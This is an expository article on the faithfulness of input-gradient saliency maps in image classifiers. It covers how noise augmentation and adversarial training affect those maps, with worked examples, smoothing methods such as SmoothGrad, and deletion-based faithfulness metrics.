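# How noise augmentation and adversarial training affect the faithfulness of neural network input gradients

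## Input gradients, noise augmentation and adversarial training

The input gradient of a neural network gives, for each input value, the rate at which the network's output changes as that value changes. For an image classifier the inputs are pixel values, so the gradient has the same shape as the image and one can draw it as a picture. People who want to know why a network labelled a photograph "gazelle" often start with this picture, since it is quick to compute and appears to show which pixels mattered. Noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, and adversarial training, which alters them to raise the network's error, both change the picture a good deal.

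### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier takes a vector x of pixel values and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. A softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities,

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)),

and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of research on small input changes that fool networks, describe this as the normal arrangement.

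The loss measures how badly the network did on an example whose true label is y. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is −log p_y. It is close to zero when the true class gets nearly all the probability and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled examples. An optimiser takes a small batch of them, computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A standard model is trained this way on images that are unaltered apart from ordinary crops and flips.

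The input gradient consists of the partial derivatives with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. A single backward pass computes all of them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the size of these derivatives. For a colour image, they took the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel, and they called the resulting picture a saliency map. A saliency map is one kind of attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as a vector that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features.

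### A linear model with three inputs

Simonyan and colleagues motivated their method with a linear model, and the case is easy to work through. Suppose a classifier has three inputs and two classes, A and B, with logits

z_A = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0x₃ and z_B = 0.

Raising x₁ by 0.1 increases z_A by 0.3, raising x₂ by 0.1 decreases it by 0.4, and changing x₃ has no effect. The gradient of z_A is therefore the list of weights, (3, −4, 0), at every input. In this case, x₂ clearly has the most influence per unit of change and x₃ has none.

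A deep network is not linear, so its slope depends on where one measures it. Near a particular image x₀ the gradient g still gives the best linear approximation,

z_c(x) ≈ z_c(x₀) + g · (x − x₀),

but the approximation is good only close to x₀, and for a deep network "close" can mean very close indeed.

### Logit gradients and loss gradients

Two different quantities go by the name of input gradient. One can differentiate a logit, usually that of the predicted class, or one can differentiate the loss. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation between them from the chain rule:

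∇L = Σ_c (p_c − t_c) ∇z_c,

where t_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient blends the logit gradients of all the classes, each weighted by the gap between its probability and its target.

If x = (1, 0.5, 2) in the example above and A is the true class, then z_A = 1, p_A = 0.73, and the loss gradient is −0.27 × (3, −4, 0), or about (−0.81, 1.08, 0). Its signs are opposite to the logit gradient's because raising the true class's score lowers the loss. At x = (2, 0.25, 2), z_A is 5 and p_A is 0.993, so the loss gradient shrinks to about (−0.02, 0.03, 0), although the logit gradient is the same. A tiny loss gradient may therefore mean only that the network is confident in the true class.

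The logit gradient has its own defect, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. If we add 5x₃ to both logits in the example, the classifier gives the same probabilities for every input, but the gradient of z_A becomes (3, −4, 5), and x₃ gets the largest score even though it has no effect on the decision. The loss gradient does not change. The example shows that the cross-entropy loss does not rule out such a shared term, but not whether ordinary training ever produces one this large.

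Even so, most attribution work uses the gradient of the logit. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, for example, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) use the logit of the predicted class and report that their results also hold for the loss. Adversarial training uses the loss gradient, so comparing two studies of "the gradient" requires checking which one each study measured.

### Why the gradients of deep networks look noisy

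A standard model's saliency map tends to look like static, with bright pixels roughly concentrated around the object. Part of the explanation is that most image networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, gives the single-unit example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function equals x, with slope 1, until x reaches 1, and then stays flat at 1, with slope 0. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 the output barely changes, while the gradient drops from 1 to 0. The example also shows a problem called saturation, since raising x from 0 to 5 takes the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 5 is zero.

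A deep network contains many such units, each on or off for a given input. The list of these states is the activation pattern, and the network is linear over the set of inputs that share a pattern, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) explains. The input space therefore divides into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the borders. Convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs and pooling layers also have this structure, according to *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018). Because such a function has no useful second derivative, *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) instead uses the difference between the gradients of two adjacent regions.

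Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, examined how much the gradient changes over a short distance. They added a single draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to an image, then moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. But the partial derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the visual noise in saliency maps may come from such "essentially meaningless local variations". They also allowed that the scattered pixels highlighted in these maps might be central to the network's decision, in which case the noisy maps are accurate.

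Depth makes the jumps worse, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled Brownian motion, with similar slopes at neighbouring points. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L with the number of layers L, which puts it below one in a thousand at ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when combined with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's signals). These results are a reason not to expect smooth gradients by default, but they don't measure how rough a trained classifier's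 gradients are, because the networks had random initial weights and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect.

### Training with random noise

Noise augmentation adds one operation to ordinary training. For a chosen standard deviation σ, each step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples (x, y).
2. For each x, draw a fresh vector v of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
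3. Compute the loss at x + v, keeping the label y.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss, as usual.

Setting σ to zero gives standard training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, already described it as well known that training with input noise sometimes greatly improves generalisation (performance on new data).

Noise augmentation was later used for robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) takes a network's most common prediction over many noisy copies of an input, which works only if the network classifies noisy copies well. A standard model may not, because in high dimensions Gaussian noise almost always moves an image far from where it started, so noisy images form practically a separate population that ordinary training does not cover. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input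 values. Noise with σ = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, moves it a distance of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, and this distance hardly varies from one draw to the next.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

Adversarial training needs a limit on how far an input may move, and therefore a measure of the size of a change δ. Three are in common use:

- the largest-entry norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest absolute value in the vector;
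- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is ordinary length;
- the sum of absolute values, ‖δ‖₁.

The vector (3, −4) has a largest-entry norm of 4, a Euclidean norm of 5 and a sum-of-absolute-values norm of 7. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of a change, measured in the chosen norm. With the largest-entry norm, every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time.

The norm that limits the perturbation determines which norm of the gradient matters. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), as for the first two inputs of the linear model, and the perturbation budget is 0.1.

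| Norm limiting the perturbation | Change that raises the output most | Rise in output | Rise as budget × norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | 0.1 × 7 (sum of absolute values) |
| Euclidean | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 0.1 × 5 (Euclidean) |
| Sum of absolute values | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.1 × 4 (largest entry) |

The norm in the last column is the dual of the norm in the first. The dual norm of a gradient g is the largest value of g · δ over all δ whose norm is at most 1. For a linear model, the budget times the dual norm of the gradient is exactly the largest increase an adversary can cause. For a deep network, this product is a first-order estimate, which is accurate when the function is nearly linear over all perturbations within the budget.

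### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in the worst possible direction, so that the network gets it wrong. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that random noise must be very large to fool most networks, whereas an adversarial change can be too small to see.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

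min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to x can produce. The outer minimum picks weights that keep this worst case low on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. With the largest-entry norm, a step size α and k steps, one round of training looks like this:

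1. Take a batch of labelled examples (x, y).
2. Start each image at a random point within the budget around x.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel by α, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative.
5. Project back into the budget: where a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value.
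6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been k moves.
7. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, with 7 steps of 2. Seven steps of 2 could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. The seven steps also add seven forward and backward passes through the network to each weight update, so training takes much more computation. With this budget, a CIFAR-10 perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most about 1.7 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the length of random noise with σ = 0.1.

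The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, so it needs less computation than PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained with this method overfits to the narrow set of examples it produces and has no resistance to PGD. They also had reasonable evidence that PGD comes near the true maximum loss. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, it ended at different places with very similar losses. They acknowledged that this doesn't rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

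Adversarial training worked as a defence, but better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A one-step attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, while an adversarially trained one kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest PGD attack tested. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD.

Bishop studied noise augmentation for generalisation, and Mądry and colleagues studied adversarial training for security. Neither training objective contains a term for whether the gradient is readable or faithful to what the model relies on. Yet Smilkov and colleagues noticed that adding noise during training made their saliency maps cleaner, and Shah and colleagues found that standard and adversarially trained models differ sharply in which parts of an image their gradients highlight. Why should training for generalisation or robustness change what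 we can learn from a gradient?

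## What faithful and smooth mean for a gradient

An input gradient is an exact derivative, apart from rounding error, so a noisy gradient map is as correct as one that outlines the object in the image. A gradient can be unfaithful only when people use it to infer something more, usually which input features the model relies on. Training can change how well the gradient indicates those features, but it can't make the derivative more correct.

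### Assumption (A)

Using input gradients to explain a prediction relies on what Shah and colleagues call assumption (A), that coordinates with larger input gradients are more relevant to the model's prediction than coordinates with smaller ones. The assumption is about the ranking of magnitudes, so signs and overall scale don't matter. Methods that combine many gradients also need some version of it. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image (often black) to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

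A saturated unit is enough to break the assumption. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂,

and suppose the prediction is "yes" whenever f is above 0.5. At the input (5, 1), f is 1.1 and the gradient is (0, 0.1), so assumption (A) puts x₂ first. But setting x₂ to zero only lowers f to 1.0, and the prediction stays the same. Setting x₁ to zero lowers f to 0.1 and changes the prediction to "no". The input with zero gradient decides the outcome.

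This verdict depends on setting inputs to zero. If x₁ drops only from 5 to 4, the output does not change, as the gradient predicts. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, for example of a reference value or a set of perturbations, and that an attribution has meaning only relative to them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but some probably arises because the methods measure different things.

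Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that makes the choice explicit. Let I be a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the user picks, and let Φ be the attribution. The infidelity of Φ at x is

E[ ( I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ].

The product I · Φ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts when we subtract I from the input, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. In the example, when I = (5, 0), the predicted drop is 0 and the actual drop is 1, so the squared error is 1. When I = (1, 0), both drops are 0, so the error is 0. Yeh and colleagues also show that if I changes one input at a time by an amount that shrinks to zero, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. By this definition, the gradient is perfectly faithful for tiny changes, so its faithfulness is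 only in dispute for larger ones.

### Features of the model and features of the data

Shah and colleagues give a second version of assumption (A), in which large gradients highlight the "discriminative task-relevant features". These features carry information about the label, whether or not a particular model uses them.

An experiment by Yeh and colleagues illustrates how a map can be right about the data but wrong about the model. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. When the picture and caption always agreed, the trained network had 90% accuracy from the picture alone and 50%, which is chance, from the caption alone. It ignored the caption even though the caption was fully informative. Yeh and colleagues then trained a second network on data in which 60% of the pictures came from the wrong class. That network had 98% accuracy from the caption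 alone and 50% from the picture alone. A map that highlights the caption would be right about the data in both cases, but wrong about the first network.

They then showed maps from both networks to 16 people and asked which half each network used. People who saw the plain gradient were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were right 53% of the time, and those who saw an attribution that minimises infidelity for the removal of the left or right half were right 88% of the time. The study was small, and the best-scoring method had an advantage because its perturbation matched the question. Still, the experimenters had good evidence of what each network relied on, and the gradient did not convey it.

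The same distinction affects removal tests that train a new network on altered images, because the new network may use features that the original did not.

### Stability, sparsity and perceptual alignment

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) lists sparsity, stability and faithfulness as separate goals for a saliency map. People also want maps that resemble the object in the image. A faithful map can lack any of the other three properties, and a map with any of them can be unfaithful.

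Stability is the easiest to separate. *NoiseGrad* (2021) uses the common definition, which is how little an explanation varies near an input while the prediction stays about the same. Yeh and colleagues measure its opposite with max-sensitivity,

max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖,

the largest change in the attribution within a radius r. A method that returns the same picture for every image and every network has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, and its picture carries no information about any of them. In the other direction, the gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) drops abruptly at x = 1, and an attribution that tracks the function's local slope has to drop with it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) contains a general proof along these lines: where the model has certain discontinuities, an explanation that is faithful near a point cannot also be stable there.

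One can also compare the change in the map with the change in the model's output instead of its input. Bhusal and colleagues make both comparisons, which can give opposite results, as described below.

Sparsity has two standard measures. Let v be the absolute values of the attribution for d features, sorted from the smallest, v₁, to the largest, v_d. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ_k (v_k / ‖v‖₁) × (d − k + ½) / d,

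Hoyer = (√d − ‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1).

Both measures are 0 when all features have the same score. When only one feature has a nonzero score, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is 1 − 1/d, which is almost 1 for an image. The gradient (3, −4, 0) from the linear model has a Gini index of 0.38 and a Hoyer score of 0.45. Multiplying the whole map by a constant changes neither measure, so a gradient can shrink without becoming sparser.

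Sparsity does not measure faithfulness. A classifier that tells day from night by a photograph's average brightness has the same gradient at every pixel. The gradient map's Gini index is 0, yet the map is exactly right because the model uses every pixel equally. A map with one bright pixel in the corner would have nearly the maximum sparsity and be wrong. Sparsity does not guarantee stability either. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training raised the gradient's Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68 and made the maps steadier under Gaussian noise on the input. But a score for how much the map changes relative to the logits, where lower is better, worsened from 2.33 to 2.55.

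Perceptual alignment may be the most misleading of the three because people notice it first. If a map for the caption-reading network outlined the frog, most viewers would find it convincing even though it would be false. Smilkov and colleagues describe how this can happen by accident. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which makes the result look sharper, but a black and white edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there. Multiplying also hides a black ball on a white background, since black pixels are 0. Shah and colleagues note that several methods with better-looking maps fail basic checks that the plain gradient passes, because their maps hardly depend on the network's weights or on the labels used in training.

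### Three meanings of "smooth"

Researchers use "smooth" for at least three properties of a gradient.

- **A small gradient norm.** The output changes little when the input moves a short distance.
- **A slowly changing gradient.** The gradients at two nearby inputs are similar.
- **A picture without speckle.** Neighbouring pixels in one map have similar values.

The size of a gradient has, on its own, little to do with faithfulness. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller but doesn't change the predicted class, the ranking of the pixels or the look of the map.

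The usual measure of how fast the gradient changes is its Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number L for which

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for all x and y in the region of interest. If f has second derivatives, they form a matrix called the Hessian, and L is the largest factor by which the Hessian stretches any vector in that region. A ReLU network has L = 0 inside each of its linear regions and no finite L across a border where the gradient jumps. Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with the formula (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βa)), has a finite curvature of at most β/4.

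Bhusal and colleagues work out the bound for a model with one unit, f(x) = H(w · x). Its gradient is H′(w · x) w, so moving from x to x′ changes the gradient by at most

max |H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

For a softplus unit with β = 1 and weights (3, −4), the gradient changes by at most 25/4, or 6.25, per unit of distance. Doubling the weights doubles the largest possible gradient but quadruples this bound. The calculation doesn't extend directly to deep networks, but it suggests that both the weights and the activation function affect how quickly the gradient can change.

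In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure speckle by splitting the map into spatial waves of different frequencies and averaging those frequencies, weighted by the map's power at each one. They call this average the expected frequency, and it is higher for grainy maps than for blurry ones.

Speckle and a fast-changing gradient are easy to confuse because deep ReLU networks tend to have both, but either can occur without the other. A linear classifier with speckled weights has a gradient that never changes, so L is zero, but every map is speckled. If f is sin(1000m), where m is the average brightness of the image, every map is a single even shade, but its sign can flip when the brightness changes by 0.003. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the two properties go together in networks trained on data like photographs,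 where neighbouring pixels are similar, so that a network whose function contains sharp changes has more fine grain in its gradient than one whose function is smooth. Their argument relies on kernel methods, which idealise networks, and they advise caution where that view conflicts with intuition. From here on, a smooth gradient means one that changes slowly.

### How far a gradient can be trusted

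Smoothness matters because it limits the error of linear extrapolation. Suppose we use the gradient at x to predict the output at x + δ. The actual change in output is the sum of the slopes along the way,

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ) · δ dt.

The prediction is ∇f(x) · δ. Subtracting it leaves the error,

∫₀¹ (∇f(x + tδ) − ∇f(x)) · δ dt.

The point x + tδ is at a distance t‖δ‖ from x, so the two gradients differ by at most L t‖δ‖, and the integrand is at most L t‖δ‖². Since the integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½,

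|error| ≤ (L/2) ‖δ‖².

Squaring this bound and averaging over perturbations shows that the gradient's infidelity is at most (L²/4) times the average of ‖I‖⁴. Yeh and colleagues derive the same relation with a looser constant. Because of the fourth power, doubling the size of the perturbations raises the bound sixteenfold.

For example, the function f(t) = t + 0.1 sin(20t) is a straight line with a small ripple. Its slope is 1 + 2 cos(20t), which is 3 at t = 0. Its second derivative is at most 40 in absolute value, so L = 40.

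| Step from 0 | Predicted change | Actual change | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0299 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.09 | 1.91 | 20 |

The slope predicts the function's change very accurately for a step of 0.01, but its prediction is almost three times too large for a step of 1. At t = 0.157 the slope is −1, opposite in sign to the function's overall trend.

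If the ripple is a hundred times smaller, the function becomes f(t) = t + 0.001 sin(20t). It never differs from the old one by more than 0.1, but its slope at 0 is 1.02, L is 0.4, and the error for a step of 1 is at most 0.2 (the actual error is 0.02). Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs but have very different gradients, and one model's gradient can be a much better guide to its behaviour than the other's.

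### From smoothness to faithfulness

It is tempting to conclude that a smoother gradient is a more faithful one. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The gradient at x is exact.
2. The gradient changes slowly, so linear extrapolation is accurate within some radius of x.
3. The changes that define "reliance" fall within that radius.
4. Reliance on a feature means the effect of changing it by a fixed amount, the same for every feature.

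If all four hold, a larger gradient means greater reliance, as assumption (A) requires.

The gradient is exact, and the extrapolation bound supports the premise about accuracy, provided L is small compared with the gradient. For a step in the gradient's own direction, the error is at most L‖δ‖ / (2‖∇f(x)‖) as a fraction of the predicted change. To keep this bound below 10%, the step must be no longer than 0.2‖∇f(x)‖ / L. At t = 0 this limit is 0.015 for the function with the large ripple and 0.51 for the one with the small ripple. Training that shrinks the gradient and its rate of change by the same factor would leave this limit unchanged.

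Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make a stronger case for smoothness. They start with all the functions a model could be, given its prediction at x, and ask whether learning the explanation leaves a less complex set. They measure complexity, roughly, by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, learning its gradient at one point doesn't reduce the complexity, because that gradient doesn't constrain the function's value at any other point, however close. The gradient becomes informative if we know that the model has small gradients and low curvature, or if someone guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Their proofs concern tabular data, but they note a parallel with image classifiers, where the gradients of robust models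 are often easier to interpret.

The argument usually fails at its premise about the size of the changes. When people ask whether a classifier relies on the dog or the grass, they have in mind removing one of them, which is a large change. Blacking out a quarter of a 32 by 32 colour image changes 768 values. If those values average about 0.5, the change has a Euclidean length of about 14. The perturbation budget that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 allows a length of at most 1.7. Even if adversarial training made the gradient constant within that budget, the network could behave differently over most of the distance to the blacked-out image.

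A very smooth function can fail in this way. Let f(x) = 1 − 0.04(5 − x)² for x between 0 and 5. The gradient changes at a rate of 0.08, five hundred times more slowly than the maximum for the large ripple. At x = 5 the slope is zero, yet setting x to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. The bound still holds, but it allows an error of (0.08/2) × 5² = 1, which is as large as the whole effect. The gradient is informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, because it rules out many functions with low curvature, but anyone who reads it as a measure of reliance will wrongly conclude that x doesn't matter.

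The premise about equal changes can fail even when the curvature is zero. In the linear model z_A = 3x₁ − 4x₂, the gradient ranks x₂ above x₁. But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.25, the two terms are 6 and −1, so setting x₁ to zero changes z_A six times as much as setting x₂ to zero. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect per unit of change while the terms measure the effect of removing an input. Yeh and colleagues call the raw gradient a local explanation and the gradient multiplied by the input a global one, and recommend comparing each only with explanations of the same type.

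Smoothness widens the region in which the gradient predicts the model's behaviour, but that region may still not include the input change someone is asking about.

### Smoothing the map afterwards

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, leaves the network alone and smooths its explanation. It adds Gaussian noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

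SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + vᵢ), where each vᵢ has standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range best balanced sharpness and structure, and that using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They judged the maps by eye because no ground truth was available. They argued that if the derivative fluctuates sharply over short distances, its value at one point is less meaningful than its average over a neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) adopts the same rationale.

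With many copies, the average approaches the expected gradient under the noise, and this equals the gradient of the expected output:

E[∇f(x + v)] = ∇ E[f(x + v)].

A SmoothGrad map is therefore the exact gradient of a version of f blurred by the noise. For the function with the large ripple, blurring gives a slope at 0 of 1 + 2e^(−200σ²), which is 1.27 with σ = 0.1 and 1.00 with σ = 0.2. Both slopes are much closer than the raw slope of 3 to the actual change of 1.09 over a step of 1, but the raw slope is much closer to the actual change over a step of 0.01, which is 2.99 per unit.

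With two inputs, the ripple can also make the gradient rank the features incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of a and b whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant, but increasing b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. SmoothGrad, when it averages over a wide enough region, gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which correctly predicts the increase of 2.

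They also prove that averaging can lower an explanation's infidelity as well as its sensitivity. The proof assumes that, across the averaged region, the model's responses to perturbations vary much less than the responses predicted by the raw maps. The ripple function meets this condition because a step of 1 from any starting point changes it by between 0.89 and 1.11, while its slope varies between −1 and 3. In tests on MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For gradients multiplied by the image, infidelity fell less on CIFAR-10, from 15.99 to 13.94, and barely changed on ImageNet, from 0.25 to 0.24. Each figure is an average over 50 images. Yeh and colleagues recommend only modest smoothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties people want from explanations, warns that averaging over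 a region can also drastically reduce faithfulness.

### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that smoothing always reduces fidelity. They define the fidelity error of a smoothed map as its distance from the raw gradient and prove that this distance is at most proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input values. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the error rose steadily as σ increased.

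In their analysis, smoothing increases agreement between the gradient maps of separately trained networks. They call this stability too, but it concerns changes to the training data rather than to the input. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the maps for the same test images. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the raw gradients scored 0.163 and the smoothed ones 0.227. The overlap between the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each map, as a fraction of all the pixels in either set, rose from 0.061 to 0.122. Even after smoothing, then, the two networks share only about 110 of their top 500 pixels. Smoothing usually increased agreement between different architectures as well, but the similarity between the maps of two newer networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, stayed at 0.201.

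Ye and Farnia's conclusions conflict with those of Yeh and colleagues mostly because the two groups define faithfulness differently. Ye and Farnia count any departure from the raw gradient as an error, whereas Yeh and colleagues measure error against the model's response to sizeable perturbations, so the raw gradient can itself be wrong. In the ripple example, replacing a slope of 3 with 1.27 reduces fidelity under the first definition. Under the second, it improves fidelity for steps of 1 and reduces it for steps of 0.01.

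Agreement between two networks' gradient maps is not evidence that the maps are faithful, because the networks may rely on different pixels, in which case faithful maps should differ. Ye and Farnia accept that the right balance depends on the use. Someone debugging a particular misclassification needs to know how that network behaves, including its quirks, while a researcher using a network to discover which part of a retinal scan indicates anaemia wants a result that would still hold after retraining.

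### Smoothing the model

The alternative is to change the network so that its own gradient is smoother. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare the two approaches using their "explanation gap", the squared distance between the gradients of the original and blurred functions, summed over the data. They can't compute this directly for every method, so they use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in.

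They trained convolutional networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using either ReLU or softplus (β = 0.9) activations. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped training each network once it reached a set validation accuracy.

| Network | Map | Expected frequency | Explanation gap (stand-in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU | SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
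| Softplus | Gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Softplus | SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The softplus network's gradient was less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and applying SmoothGrad to it removed little more grain. A pretrained vision transformer showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.001, compared with 0.017 for a pretrained ResNet-50.

This is good evidence that changing the model can remove speckle without substituting another function at the explanation stage, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness. The softplus network is a different model from the ReLU network, so its cleaner map doesn't explain the ReLU network's predictions. The stand-in measure also ignores where the highlights are. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that a map shifted from the dog to an empty corner would have a gap of zero. A plain gradient also has a gap of zero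 by definition, whatever the model. This is true even of the saturated classifier at the start of this section, whose gradient ranks its two inputs in the wrong order for anyone asking what removing each input would do.

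## How faithfulness is measured

A gradient always matches the network's local slope, so most faithfulness tests make larger changes to the image and compare the network's response with what the attribution implies. Researchers designed nearly all of these tests to compare explanation methods on one network. Using them to compare the gradients of a standard network with those of a robust one raises further problems.

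### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels or small patches from an image, starting with those that have the highest attribution, and records the network's output after each step. Removing a pixel means overwriting it with some other value, such as black or the average colour. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) is the source of the usual score, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With L removal steps, it is

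AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ_{k=0}^{L} ( f(x) − f(x_k) ),

where x_k is the image after k removals. When the replacement values are random, the score also averages over them, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) spells out.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give a small example. They leave out the k = 0 term, which is always zero, and divide by the number of features. Their model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and the output

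f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄.

The correct ranking is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃. Setting the features to zero one by one gives these total drops:

| Features removed | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A perfect ranking scores 0.75, only 0.125 more than the 0.625 that a random order scores on average. Without the random average, a reader could not tell whether 0.75 was a good score.

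When the least important features are removed first, a low score is better because the output should hold steady until the end. Removing the most important pixels first tests the top of the map's ranking, while removing the least important first tests the bottom (*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, 2022).

*RISE* (2018) paired deletion with an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and records how fast the class probability rises. Researchers often summarise each test by the area under its probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

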